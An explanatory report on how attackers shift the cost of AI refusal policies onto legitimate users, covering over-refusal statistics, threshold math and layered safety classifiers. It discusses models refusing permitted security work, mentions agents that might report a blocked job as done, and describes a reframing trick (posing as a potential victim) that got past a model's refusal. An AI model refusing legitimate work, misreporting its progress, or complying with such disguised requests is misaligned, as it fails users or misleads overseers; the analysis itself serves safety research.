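# How adversarial users shift the cost of refusal policies onto benign users

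## What a false refusal is and how an attacker can cause one

Providers of large language models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, train their models to refuse some requests and add filters that block others. They do this to keep a small number of people from getting help with serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making dangerous pathogens. But a provider cannot see why somebody is asking, so it also turns away people with legitimate purposes whose requests look like the harmful ones. A false refusal, also called an over-refusal, occurs when a provider refuses a legitimate request, blocks it or hands it to a weaker model. Some false refusals happen only because strangers to the refused user try to misuse the same model.

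Suppose a programmer who maintains an online shop's login page learns that it has a security flaw. The programmer asks a model to repair the code and then to write a short program that attacks the old version, because running that program against the new version is the most direct way to check the repair. An intruder looking for other shops with the same flaw would ask for the same program. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version of Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reviews and patches code but refuses to write such demonstration attacks, known as proof-of-concept exploits. The programmer would therefore get help with the repair but not with the test. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that finding, fixing and testing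 form a single loop that defenders go through every day. If so, the refusal interrupts their routine work.

### The terms

Safeguards can also make the opposite error, a miss, by letting a malicious request through, as when the intruder gets the exploit by posing as the shop's programmer. Both errors are most likely with dual-use requests, whose answers can serve legitimate or harmful ends. Anthropic, describing the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, divides cybersecurity requests into four classes. Writing ransomware is prohibited. Developing exploits, or breaking into a system with its owner's permission to test it, is high-risk dual use. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk dual use, and fixing a known flaw is benign. According to Anthropic, whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorization. The text of a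 request is not enough to establish either.

Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that score a request or the model's answer for danger, make many of the decisions about what to block. The provider sets a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. Suppose the programmer's request for a test exploit scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system would allow it at a threshold of 0.7 but block the same request at 0.5.

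The number of false refusals for each malicious request stopped depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are malicious. For example, if a provider receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious, and its classifier errs 1% of the time on both malicious and legitimate requests, it will stop 99 malicious requests and block 9,999 legitimate ones. That is about a hundred legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one stopped. The ratio is this high because malicious requests are rare, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time.

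An external cost is a loss that one party causes others without compensating them. Email spam is a common teaching example. Reiley and Rao (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that society loses $100 for every $1 of profit a spammer makes. When a filter sends a job offer to the junk folder because it resembles spam, the filter made the error, but people run filters because of spammers. The programmer's refused request is a similar loss, though one can dispute calling it an "external cost" because the attacker causes it only through the provider's own decision.

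### From the attacker's disguise to the refused user

The route from the one to the other, in outline, is this:

1. People who want harmful help word their requests as a legitimate user would.
2. The provider sees the words but not the purpose.
3. The provider blocks some or all of the region of requests that both groups send.
4. Legitimate users whose requests fall in that region go without the answer.

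Posing as a defender can take very little effort. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies. The model declined. They then wrote as someone who feared such treatment from a coworker and wanted to be prepared, and the model supplied a list of tactics with sample phrases. Anyone who wants to make a coworker unhappy can send the second message. The researchers point out that an attacker has reason to keep up the act whenever the expected benefit of the advice outweighs the effort of imitating a defender.

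Mattsson and colleagues use a small game to show that sometimes even a very clever model can't find advice that helps only the honest party. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and two players, one of them the honest defender, each choose a place to search. If only one of them chooses correctly, that player scores 1 and the other 0; otherwise they score 1/2 each. Without advice, each player's expected score is 1/2. If an AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender's expected score rises to 3/4. But if the AI doesn't know who is asking, and so has to tell both players or neither, the defender's expected score stays at 1/2.

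The main theorem is about players who know all the facts but lack the computing power to work out their best play. In nearly every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can derive the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that this is an easier kind of task than finding either strategy from scratch. So if the AI gives everyone the same advice, and that advice always lets the defender play perfectly, an attacker with at least the defender's computing power can play perfectly too.

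This result covers only perfect help in pure conflicts, and most requests to a chatbot involve neither. Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which the AI raises the defender's expected score from 1/2 to 3/4 by publicly revealing some facts and withholding others. Revealing everything would not have raised the score. An overlap between attackers' and defenders' requests therefore does not always force a refusal, but it does rule out a general guarantee that careful wording can spare the provider the choice.

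OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone patching software or someone planning to exploit it, and that because of this ambiguity, restrictions meant to prevent harm have made good-faith work harder. Stating a purpose doesn't help users much either. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems, so every prompt was legitimate. The models, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorization (for instance, "I'm on the blue team") and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove the mention, refusals fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to treat such statements as a trick, since attackers often fake them, or that a justification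 marks the topic as sensitive. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right. If the first is, attackers have taken away a signal that honest users could otherwise have relied on.

A provider may block requests that are not clearly dangerous. Anthropic intended Fable 5's classifiers to block high-risk dual-use requests until it had better ways to limit access to people it knows are trustworthy, though it acknowledged that many of these activities are daily work for security professionals. It also added a safety margin by deliberately blocking requests it thought were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that users experience this margin as refusals of reasonable requests.

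The range of blocked requests can grow without a successful attack, or any attack at all. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported one way around Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic responded by training a stricter classifier, which flagged harmless coding more often. The same month, an Anthropic spokesperson discussing a different set of safeguards told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers "to respond to new threats".

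### Which refusals to count

The attacker-caused cost is the loss from false refusals that would not happen if nobody sought harmful help, all else equal. If L(a) is the loss to legitimate users from false refusals when the number and skill of attackers is a, this cost is L(a) − L(0). A rise from a to a higher level b adds L(b) − L(a).

Here, "all else equal" means that the model stays as its makers trained it, and that the law and the company's sense of what would embarrass it stay the same. The people who seek harmful help are gone, and the provider knows this (otherwise it would go on blocking as a precaution) and can reset its thresholds. A comparison with a world that had never known misuse would be less useful. Hardly anyone there would have trained a model to refuse, so nearly every false refusal, even the silliest, would count as caused by attackers.

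Most refusals that come from training on surface wording still count as false under that comparison. The standard example, used in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is "How to kill a python process", an ordinary request about stopping a computer program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, by Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), examines how such errors arise. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, but harmful requests usually contain harmless parts, and the model learns to associate those with refusing too. A request for help creating a fake testimonial video, for example, includes the words "can you help me" and the idea of creating a video. Xue, Qi and colleagues removed the harmful intent from a set of training requests and tested a version of Llama 3 on what remained. The model had little tendency to refuse at first, and refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training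 on only the harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary harmless examples, it still refused 71%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces part of the problem to the stock phrases that open refusals in the training data, which can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues.

This kind of training can make a model refuse plainly harmless requests. In one experiment by Xue and colleagues, the trained model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers instead drew the harmless training examples from the stripped requests, the refusal rate fell to 1%. However, attacks then succeeded somewhat more often, with the success rate on one test set rising from 1.4% to 8%.

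Other refusals have still less to do with attackers. A company may decline to have its model write a crude joke because it fears for its brand. A legal duty may oblige it to cut people off: when a US export order in June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from two of its models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot and suspended access for everyone. (The order followed the Amazon report, so fear of attackers played some part even there.)

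Some false refusals are more reasonably attributed to a poor classifier than to attackers. A user of the code editor Cursor complained in a bug report, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), that a usage-policy block had stopped requests as trivial as changing a setting from true to false. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, the block stopped requests that no attacker would gain anything from. It would still disappear if all attackers vanished, because the provider could then switch the filter off, so that comparison alone makes the block seem attacker-caused. A second comparison keeps the attackers and improves the classifier. Blocks that would then disappear, with no increase in missed attacks, are more reasonably attributed to the engineering.

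Most published refusal rates combine all of these causes. Benchmarks typically give a model harmless prompts that look harmful and count the refusals, without recording why each one occurred. The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers chose the prompts. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on five such collections. The average refusal rate ranged from 6% on one collection to 40% on their own, which included only prompts that at least one model had refused. At most, such rates measure false refusals from all causes together, not how many of them attackers cause for legitimate users.

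### Costs other than a plain refusal

Counts of refusals also miss cases where a provider withholds help without refusing. When the classifiers on Fable 5 stopped a request, Anthropic notified the user and passed the request to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. It did the same with biology requests, including some that were very likely benign. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. How much the user loses depends on the task. The weaker model may fix a simple bug just as well, but a user working on a subtle flaw may have chosen the stronger model solely for the ability the weaker one lacks. A model can also answer in generalities that the user can't act on. Campbell and colleagues counted this as a form of refusal, along with advice to consult a professional.

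Safety checks can also delay answers. OpenAI runs additional checks on some requests to GPT-5.6 about cybersecurity or biology, though the user can choose a faster but less capable model instead of waiting. After a series of requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky, the checks may temporarily apply to everything the account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. OpenAI may also temporarily limit API access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, and it acknowledges that legitimate defensive work may occasionally trigger these limits.

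A false refusal also leaves the user with the work of asking again. OpenAI advises people whose permitted request has failed to narrow it and omit exploit details that the defensive purpose does not need, but warns that rewording may not work. Campbell and colleagues worry more about unsupervised AI agents, which, unlike people, may be unable to rephrase a request and could leave a system exposed while reporting the job as done.

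Users can avoid some blocks by proving who they are, but this takes time and personal information. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as it stood in October 2026, an individual security researcher needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. With limited exceptions, participants must let Anthropic retain their data. The company aims to decide applications for the basic tier in two days and those for authorized break-in testing in two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed the latter. Approved users may still be blocked from some work that their tier allows.

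## How the best threshold depends on the number and disguise of attackers

Wherever a provider sets the threshold of a safety classifier, it accepts some false refusals in exchange for fewer missed attacks. Signal detection theory gives a rule for finding the best threshold, meaning the one that minimizes the combined loss to refused users and victims of misuse. The rule lets us calculate how many more legitimate requests a provider following it would refuse if attackers became more numerous or harder to recognize. Providers also worry about law, reputation and revenue, so the rule is a benchmark and may not describe what they do.

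### Deriving the rule

Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score s. Let f_A(s) be the density of scores among malicious requests, meaning how common scores near s are within that group, and let f_B(s) be the density among legitimate requests. The base rate is p. Answering a malicious request does harm H, and refusing a single legitimate one causes a loss L (L(a) above was the total loss). Correct decisions cause no harm or loss.

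The provider has to treat all requests that score near s alike, because the score is its only information about them.

1. Malicious requests with this score occur in proportion to p × f_A(s), so answering everything here costs p × f_A(s) × H.
2. Legitimate requests with this score occur in proportion to (1 − p) × f_B(s), so blocking everything here costs (1 − p) × f_B(s) × L.
3. Blocking is cheaper when the cost of answering exceeds the cost of blocking. Rearranging that inequality gives the rule: block when

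f_A(s) / f_B(s) > (1 − p)L / (pH)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more common the score is among malicious requests than among legitimate ones. The right side, K, is the smallest ratio at which blocking is worthwhile. K falls when malicious requests become more common or more harmful, and rises when refusals do more harm.

The same rule can be written as a probability: block a request if the chance that it is malicious exceeds L/(L + H). This threshold is 1/2 if both errors do equal harm. It changes if the harms differ, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) gives an example in which it falls to 1/4. With AI misuse it could fall much further. If answering a malicious request does 10,000 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one, the provider should block any request with more than a 1 in 10,001 chance of being malicious. Nearly all the requests it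 blocks could then be legitimate even though the threshold is correct. The safety margin that Anthropic added for Fable 5 follows from this rule whenever H is much larger than L.

Nobody knows p, H or L precisely. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) observes that priors and costs usually come from "educated guesses", and that designers therefore often compute the likelihood ratio separately and leave the threshold adjustable. A provider that comes to believe attacks are more common can then tighten its filter quickly, without retraining, and will do so whether or not the belief is correct.

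Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) write in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that the best threshold depends on the base rate, the payoffs from right and wrong decisions, and how similar the two groups look. Attackers can raise the base rate by sending more requests, and can make the groups look more similar by disguising those requests.

### More attackers

To put numbers on this, suppose that scores in both groups follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with a standard deviation of 1. Legitimate requests average 0 and malicious ones average d, so d measures how well the classifier separates them. The likelihood ratio at score s is then e raised to the power (ds − d²/2). Setting this equal to K and taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

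t = d/2 + ln(K)/d

The term d/2 is the midpoint between the two averages. If K is 1, the provider puts the threshold there and makes both errors equally often. If K is above 1, the provider raises the threshold and blocks less.

For illustration, let d be 3 and H be 10,000 times L. If 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, K is about 10 and the best threshold is 2.27. The provider refuses about 1.2% of legitimate requests and misses 23% of malicious ones. If 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, K is about 1, the best threshold drops to 1.5, and both error rates are about 6.7%.

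This tenfold rise adds 90 malicious requests per million, and false refusals rise from about 11,700 to about 66,800. That is about 610 more false refusals for each added malicious request, even though legitimate users behave as they did before and the classifier is just as good.

The added malicious requests also do harm directly, because the number that get through rises from 2.3 to 6.7 per million. Averaged over the 90 added requests, this harm is about 485L each, compared with 610L from false refusals. Refused users therefore bear more of the added loss in this example than the victims of misuse do, partly because the filter blocks most malicious requests. Without the filter, each malicious request would do the full harm of 10,000L.

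The figure of 610 is an average over one range. Raising the share of malicious requests from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 adds about 1,160 false refusals for each extra malicious request, while raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds about 180. The number falls because a provider that already blocks a large share of doubtful requests has fewer left to start blocking.

As p approaches zero, K grows without limit and the provider stops blocking, so this model would produce no false refusals if nobody sought harmful help. Every false refusal in the example is therefore attacker-caused under the earlier definition, including those that a better classifier would have avoided.

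The rule counts requests rather than people, which matters when one person tries many times. If an attacker sends the same question in 1,000 wordings, p goes up, but 1,000 answers may do little more harm than one. The average harm H per request then falls, and the product pH, on which the threshold depends, may hardly change. A provider that counted the full harm for every attempt would tighten its filter too much.

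Mistakes about H matter in the same way as mistakes about p, and their effects are lopsided. If 1 request in 10,000 is malicious and the best false-positive rate is 6.7%, a provider that underestimates the harm tenfold will refuse 1.2% of legitimate requests, 5.5 percentage points too few, while one that overestimates it tenfold will refuse 23%, about 16 points too many. Lynn and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for a commuter deciding from the look of the sky whether to cycle. Equal changes in how bad it would be to get wet moved the best threshold by unequal amounts.

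### Better-disguised attackers

Attackers can also cause more false refusals without sending more requests. If they learn to write more like legitimate users, the two curves move closer and d falls. With 1 malicious request in 10,000, cutting d from 3 to 2 raises both error rates from 6.7% to about 16%. In a million requests, this adds about 92,000 false refusals, more than the tenfold rise in malicious requests did.

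The table gives the best error rates for several base rates, with H still 10,000 times L.

| Malicious share of requests | False-positive rate, d = 3 | Miss rate, d = 3 | False-positive rate, d = 2 | Miss rate, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 51% | 0.05% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.2% | 23% | 1.6% | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 1.2% | 56% | 1.6% |

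In this model, more malicious requests always lower the best threshold and increase false refusals. Better disguise usually does the same, but the top row is an exception. With 1 malicious request in a million, cutting d from 3 to 2 lowers the best false-positive rate from about 0.12% to 0.05%, because the filter becomes barely worth using. With no filter, the loss would be 10,000L per million requests. The best filter reduces that to about 6,300L when d = 3, but only to about 9,500L when d = 2. The provider then does better to block only the few most suspicious requests.

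With these normal curves, further disguise raises false refusals while the best filter catches more than half of the malicious requests, and lowers false refusals once it catches less than half.

The false-positive rate at the best threshold also has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the shape of the curves. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) derives this ceiling for a general choice between two hypotheses. For refusals, it equals the share of malicious requests caught, multiplied by pH/((1 − p)L), because the rule blocks a request only when the expected harm prevented is at least as large as the expected loss. With 1 malicious request in a million and H = 10,000L, the ceiling is 1%, however well attackers disguise themselves.

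All this assumes that the provider is willing to let more malicious requests through when its filter gets worse, which some providers may not be. If a provider keeps its miss rate at 6.7% when d falls from 3 to 2, it will refuse 31% of legitimate requests instead of the best rate of 16%. In the one-in-a-million case, a provider that kept its miss rate constant would refuse 2.1% of legitimate requests, so disguise would raise false refusals there as well. If the provider instead keeps its false positive rate constant, a worse filter only increases misses.

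### How well real systems separate the two groups

Values of 2 and 3 for d are realistic for current systems, at least on standard tests. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured d for 13 models by comparing how often each refused unsafe and safe requests, and found values from about 1 to 4. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.9 and GPT-6 Astra 3.1, but these figures are rough because the study tested the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the others.

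They also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. Every model was more willing to refuse when the prompt put refusing first than when it put answering first. Separation changed much less, with averages from about 2.3 to 2.5 across the kinds of prompt that differed most. More detailed instructions made models refuse more without reliably helping them tell safe requests from unsafe ones. If this holds in deployed products, a provider that responds to an attack by writing stricter instructions will mostly get fewer misses at the expense of more false refusals.

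Dedicated classifiers give similar values of d. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes one that catches 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses when its threshold allows 5% false positives. If its scores followed the normal curves of the example, d would be about 2.4 for requests and 3.1 for responses. The next best model caught 66.1% of the requests, which corresponds to a d of about 2.1. However, some classifiers' scores fit the curves badly. Scores from reasoning models tend to cluster near 0 or 1, so raising the threshold enough to meet the 5% limit discards many correct detections.

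Attackers can be much harder to distinguish from the legitimate users who most resemble them than from other users. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on harmless requests matched to harmful ones. The main probes, using thresholds set on other data, blocked most of the harmless requests. Some other classifiers blocked fewer but missed many harmful requests. Good results on one standard benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

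The average false-positive rate across all users can therefore be misleading. Suppose that a million requests include 10,000 about exploiting software flaws, and that all 100 malicious requests are among these. A provider that recognizes the topic can answer all the other requests. But within the topic, 1 request in 100 is malicious, and if d is 2 there, the best threshold blocks about 90% of the legitimate requests. The false-positive rate over all topics is only 0.9%, because the wrongful refusals all fall on the people whose work is closest to what attackers do.

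### What it costs legitimate users to adapt

So far only the attackers have changed their behavior. Legitimate users can respond too, by rewording a request, explaining it or proving who they are. A request that gets answered this way no longer counts as a false refusal, but the user's extra effort is still a loss.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of loss in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. Strategic classification is the part of machine learning that deals with people who alter their data to get a better decision from an algorithm. Their main example is lending, where even creditworthy people open extra credit lines to raise their scores.

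In their model, an institution publishes a rule for accepting applicants. Each applicant has features x and is either qualified or not. After seeing the rule, an applicant can change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, so applicants change their features only if this gets them accepted at a cost of 1 or less. Changing features doesn't make anyone more qualified.

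Let ℓ(x) be the probability that someone with features x is qualified. The model also assumes that moving to features with a higher ℓ always has a cost, which grows with the distance, and that moving to a lower ℓ is free. Under this assumption, Milli and colleagues show that any rule the institution might use has the same accuracy and the same cost to applicants as accepting everyone whose ℓ reaches some threshold τ.

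They define the social burden of a rule as the average, over all qualified people, of the least each would have to spend to be accepted:

B(τ) = E[lowest c(x, x′) such that x′ is accepted | qualified]

The measure includes people who decide that acceptance isn't worth the price, and it counts what they would have had to pay.

If nobody gamed the rule, the institution would be most accurate with a bar of 0.5, accepting anyone more likely than not to be qualified. Under the theorem, when people do game it, accuracy peaks at some bar τ* that is at least 0.5, and the social burden never falls as the bar rises. Any bar more accurate than 0.5 must therefore be higher and impose a greater burden on qualified people. Lowering the bar would let in even more people who are probably unqualified. Raising it keeps them out, but also moves it further from every qualified person below it.

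For example, suppose that raising ℓ by 0.1 costs 0.4, so nobody will raise it by more than 0.25. With the bar at 0.5, everyone who starts at 0.25 or above is accepted, including many unqualified people. The institution can restore its accuracy by moving the bar to 0.75, which only those who start at 0.5 or above will reach. These are exactly the people it would have accepted with the bar at 0.5 if nobody gamed. But a qualified applicant at 0.6, who would have had no cost with the bar at 0.5, now has a cost of 0.6 to be accepted.

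Milli and colleagues treat every threshold from 0.5 to τ* (0.75 in this example) as defensible, depending on how much weight the institution gives to the burden. Above τ*, lowering the threshold would improve accuracy without adding to the burden, so there is no reason to set it that high. They argue that a point between the extremes is often right. After a disaster, for instance, an aid organization needs to keep people from gaming its rule, but those in real need may find it very hard to change how they appear in the data. Milli and colleagues also suggest raising the threshold gradually where people learn to game a rule only gradually.

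Many researchers in this field still leave the burden out of their measure of loss. Under the standard measure, which *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) also uses, accepting a qualified person counts as a correct decision with zero loss, even if that person had to change their features to be accepted. A provider that counted only final refusals would overlook the same burden.

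### Where the model fits AI refusals

The closest match is proof of identity. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes answering dual-use requests only for verified users. A security researcher who sends Anthropic a photo ID and waits for approval goes to that trouble to change what the provider can see. This is a social burden in Milli and colleagues' sense, and the researcher bears it because attackers would otherwise claim the same status with no effort.

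Other parts of the model fit less well. It assumes that people know the rule and that moving toward acceptance helps them. Users of AI models usually have to guess what triggered a block, and acting on a reasonable guess can make refusal more likely. For example, Campbell and colleagues found that among prompts with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", models refused 50.0% of those that mentioned authorization and 28.7% of the rest.

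When a provider blocks a category of work for everyone, users have no accepted x′ to move to, however much effort they make, so the social burden is undefined. A count of false refusals includes the benign requests blocked this way but omits the effort of people who do get through, so a full account of the cost needs both measures.

The model also makes the doubtful assumption that acceptance is worth 1 to everyone. An attacker who expects a large ransom may put far more work into getting an answer than a student with a homework problem, so extra hurdles could drive away the student first. The model further assumes that the effort needed to change features depends only on the features, so it is the same for a qualified and an unqualified person who look alike. This assumption fails for a good identity check, which is useful because showing a real ID is much easier than forging one.

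The institution in the model also regains all the accuracy it lost to gaming. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, note as a known result that the best achievable accuracy is the same with gaming as without it. Disguise in the earlier example is worse because no threshold restores the old error rates when d falls from 3 to 2. Legitimate users may therefore face both more refusals and more work to avoid them.

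Milli and colleagues count both kinds of error equally, so their starting threshold is 0.5. If the harm from answering an attacker (H) were 10,000 times the loss from refusing an honest user (L), a provider would answer only requests with at least a 10,000 in 10,001 chance of being legitimate. Their argument still works from that starting point, since a stricter threshold is still harder for honest users to meet, but the range of defensible thresholds would be very different.

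### Unequal costs and secret rules

Adapting is harder for some people than for others. Milli and colleagues show that if the same change takes one group κ times as much effort as another, and the groups are otherwise alike, its burden is κ times as large, so the gap widens whenever the institution raises the bar. Something similar happens when the effort is equal but the qualified members of one group start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so they would have to raise their scores more to meet a higher bar.

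This is hard to correct. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) finds that well-chosen separate thresholds for each group can reduce the disadvantaged group's relative burden, but that accepting the same share of each group may not. Milli and colleagues also cite a concurrent study in which subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs could leave everyone worse off. An AI provider using separate thresholds would need to know which group each user belongs to, and attackers would have a reason to claim membership in the group with the looser threshold.

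An institution can also influence how hard its classifier is to game. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a classifier whose weights affect how hard each feature is to manipulate. A version that anticipated this effect made manipulation harder and was more accurate than one that ignored it. In Milli and colleagues' terms, though, making every feature harder to change would also raise the burden on qualified people, unless the added difficulty fell mainly on the unqualified.

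Hikri and Rosenfeld drop the assumption that people know the exact rule. Their institution discloses a set of possible rules and privately picks one, and cautious applicants adapt only if they can satisfy all of them. In their example, an employer announces that an interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, so candidates have to prepare for both. Adding possible rules to the set can raise the social burden but never lower it. A user who doesn't know which words trigger a safety classifier is in a similar position, and may strip out every technical detail, including some needed for a good answer.

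But secrecy doesn't always hurt legitimate users. Hikri and Rosenfeld find that if the institution chooses its rule and the degree of vagueness together, allowing more vagueness can plausibly lower the burden on these users. Uncertainty discourages some unqualified people from trying to game the rule, so the institution may not need such a high bar. Their experiments used simulated behavior and assumed that people won't make the effort to adapt unless success is certain. An attacker who can easily try a chatbot again and again has no reason to be so cautious.

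## How providers build and tune refusal systems

The calculations above used one classifier with one threshold. Large providers run several safeguards in sequence, so the shop programmer's request for a test exploit can fail before the model starts to answer, when the model itself declines, or partway through the answer.

### The three layers

An input classifier screens each request first. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. A constitution on chemical weapons, for example, lists explaining high-school chemistry as allowed and purifying restricted chemicals as blocked. A language model generates example requests and answers for both categories, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed category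 essential for limiting false refusals. Anthropic can quickly change a finished classifier's threshold, but it has to revise the constitution and retrain to teach the classifier a new distinction, as it did for biology in August 2026.

If the programmer's request gets through, the model may still decline. This trained refusal has no numerical threshold, so a provider adjusts it mainly by further training. The system prompt can shift it too, though Gupta and Tanwisuth found that this mostly trades one kind of error for the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company trained into Astra and can switch on for accounts it considers higher-risk. The model then refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it would normally do.

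The last layer is a filter on the output. Anthropic's 2025 filter rescores the answer at every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes the threshold. A long answer therefore has many chances to be cut off by a false alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system. Its developers averaged one classifier's scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd token could not block a whole answer.

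These layers differ in how much context they can use. The model has the whole conversation, so it can consider that it has just repaired the login page for the same programmer. An input classifier can also process the conversation, but it must predict what the answer will contain. Anthropic's 2025 output filter processed only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output filters with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Even the full conversation doesn't establish that the programmer really runs the shop.

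Classifiers can stop most of the attacks that get past a model's refusal training. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the requests that paid testers had used against an early version of the system. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time when the model had only its refusal training, 2% of the time with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers.

False refusals accumulate when any layer can block a request by itself. Suppose three layers each block 1% of legitimate requests and miss 20% of malicious ones. If they all err on the same requests, the combined system performs the same as one layer. If their errors are independent, it misses only 0.8% of malicious requests but blocks almost 3% of legitimate ones. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that their errors overlap less. That makes the system harder to attack,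 but by the same arithmetic it should also raise false refusals.

A provider can avoid some of this cost by averaging the layers' scores. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of two classifiers of different types and set the threshold so that the pair still flagged only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The pair let fewer attacks through than either classifier did alone at the same flag rate. (They chose the weights on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well.)

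### Tuning to a false-positive budget

A provider can choose a threshold by first deciding what share of legitimate requests the system may block, then stopping as many attacks as possible within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds on a set of attack attempts and kept the best one that met three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for multi-turn conversations and could not exceed 5% for single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, it could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

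Before this tuning, Anthropic had put robustness first in an early prototype, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, its chat product. An improved version that also covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74%. A third system, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. With this system, the model refused over 95% of attack attempts that differed from those used to train the classifiers, compared with 14% without it.

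If the scores followed the normal curves used earlier, these results would imply a separation d of a little over 4, well above the 2 to 3 in the earlier examples. This is probably partly because few ordinary conversations involve topics close to chemical weapons. On chemistry questions, Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives.

### Escalating before refusing

Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed with a two-stage cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Because a flag at the first stage only triggers a second check, the provider can set the first threshold low and tolerate many false alarms.

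In the first cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the more accurate second one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The total was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the accurate classifier on everything. The production version starts with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes while it writes, so this stage adds almost no compute. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the total to about 0.055. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the second classifier and 500 would end in a refusal.

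The table compares four of Anthropic's systems. It shows the computing power each uses relative to the first system. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got harmful answers to more than five of the testers' target questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
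| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues set classifier thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The 0.05% in the last row comes from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the finished system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure includes any real attacks the system caught, so false refusals were at most 0.05% of queries.

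They contrast this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the new design seems to explain little of the difference. Their version of the older design, tuned to the same 0.1% on WildChat, refused only 0.073%. Most of the fall must therefore have come from something else, such as stricter limits on false positives, better training or a different sample of traffic. The probe's main advantage is that it takes little compute, since the cascade without it refused slightly fewer queries. The weakness counts are too small to rank the last three systems with confidence.

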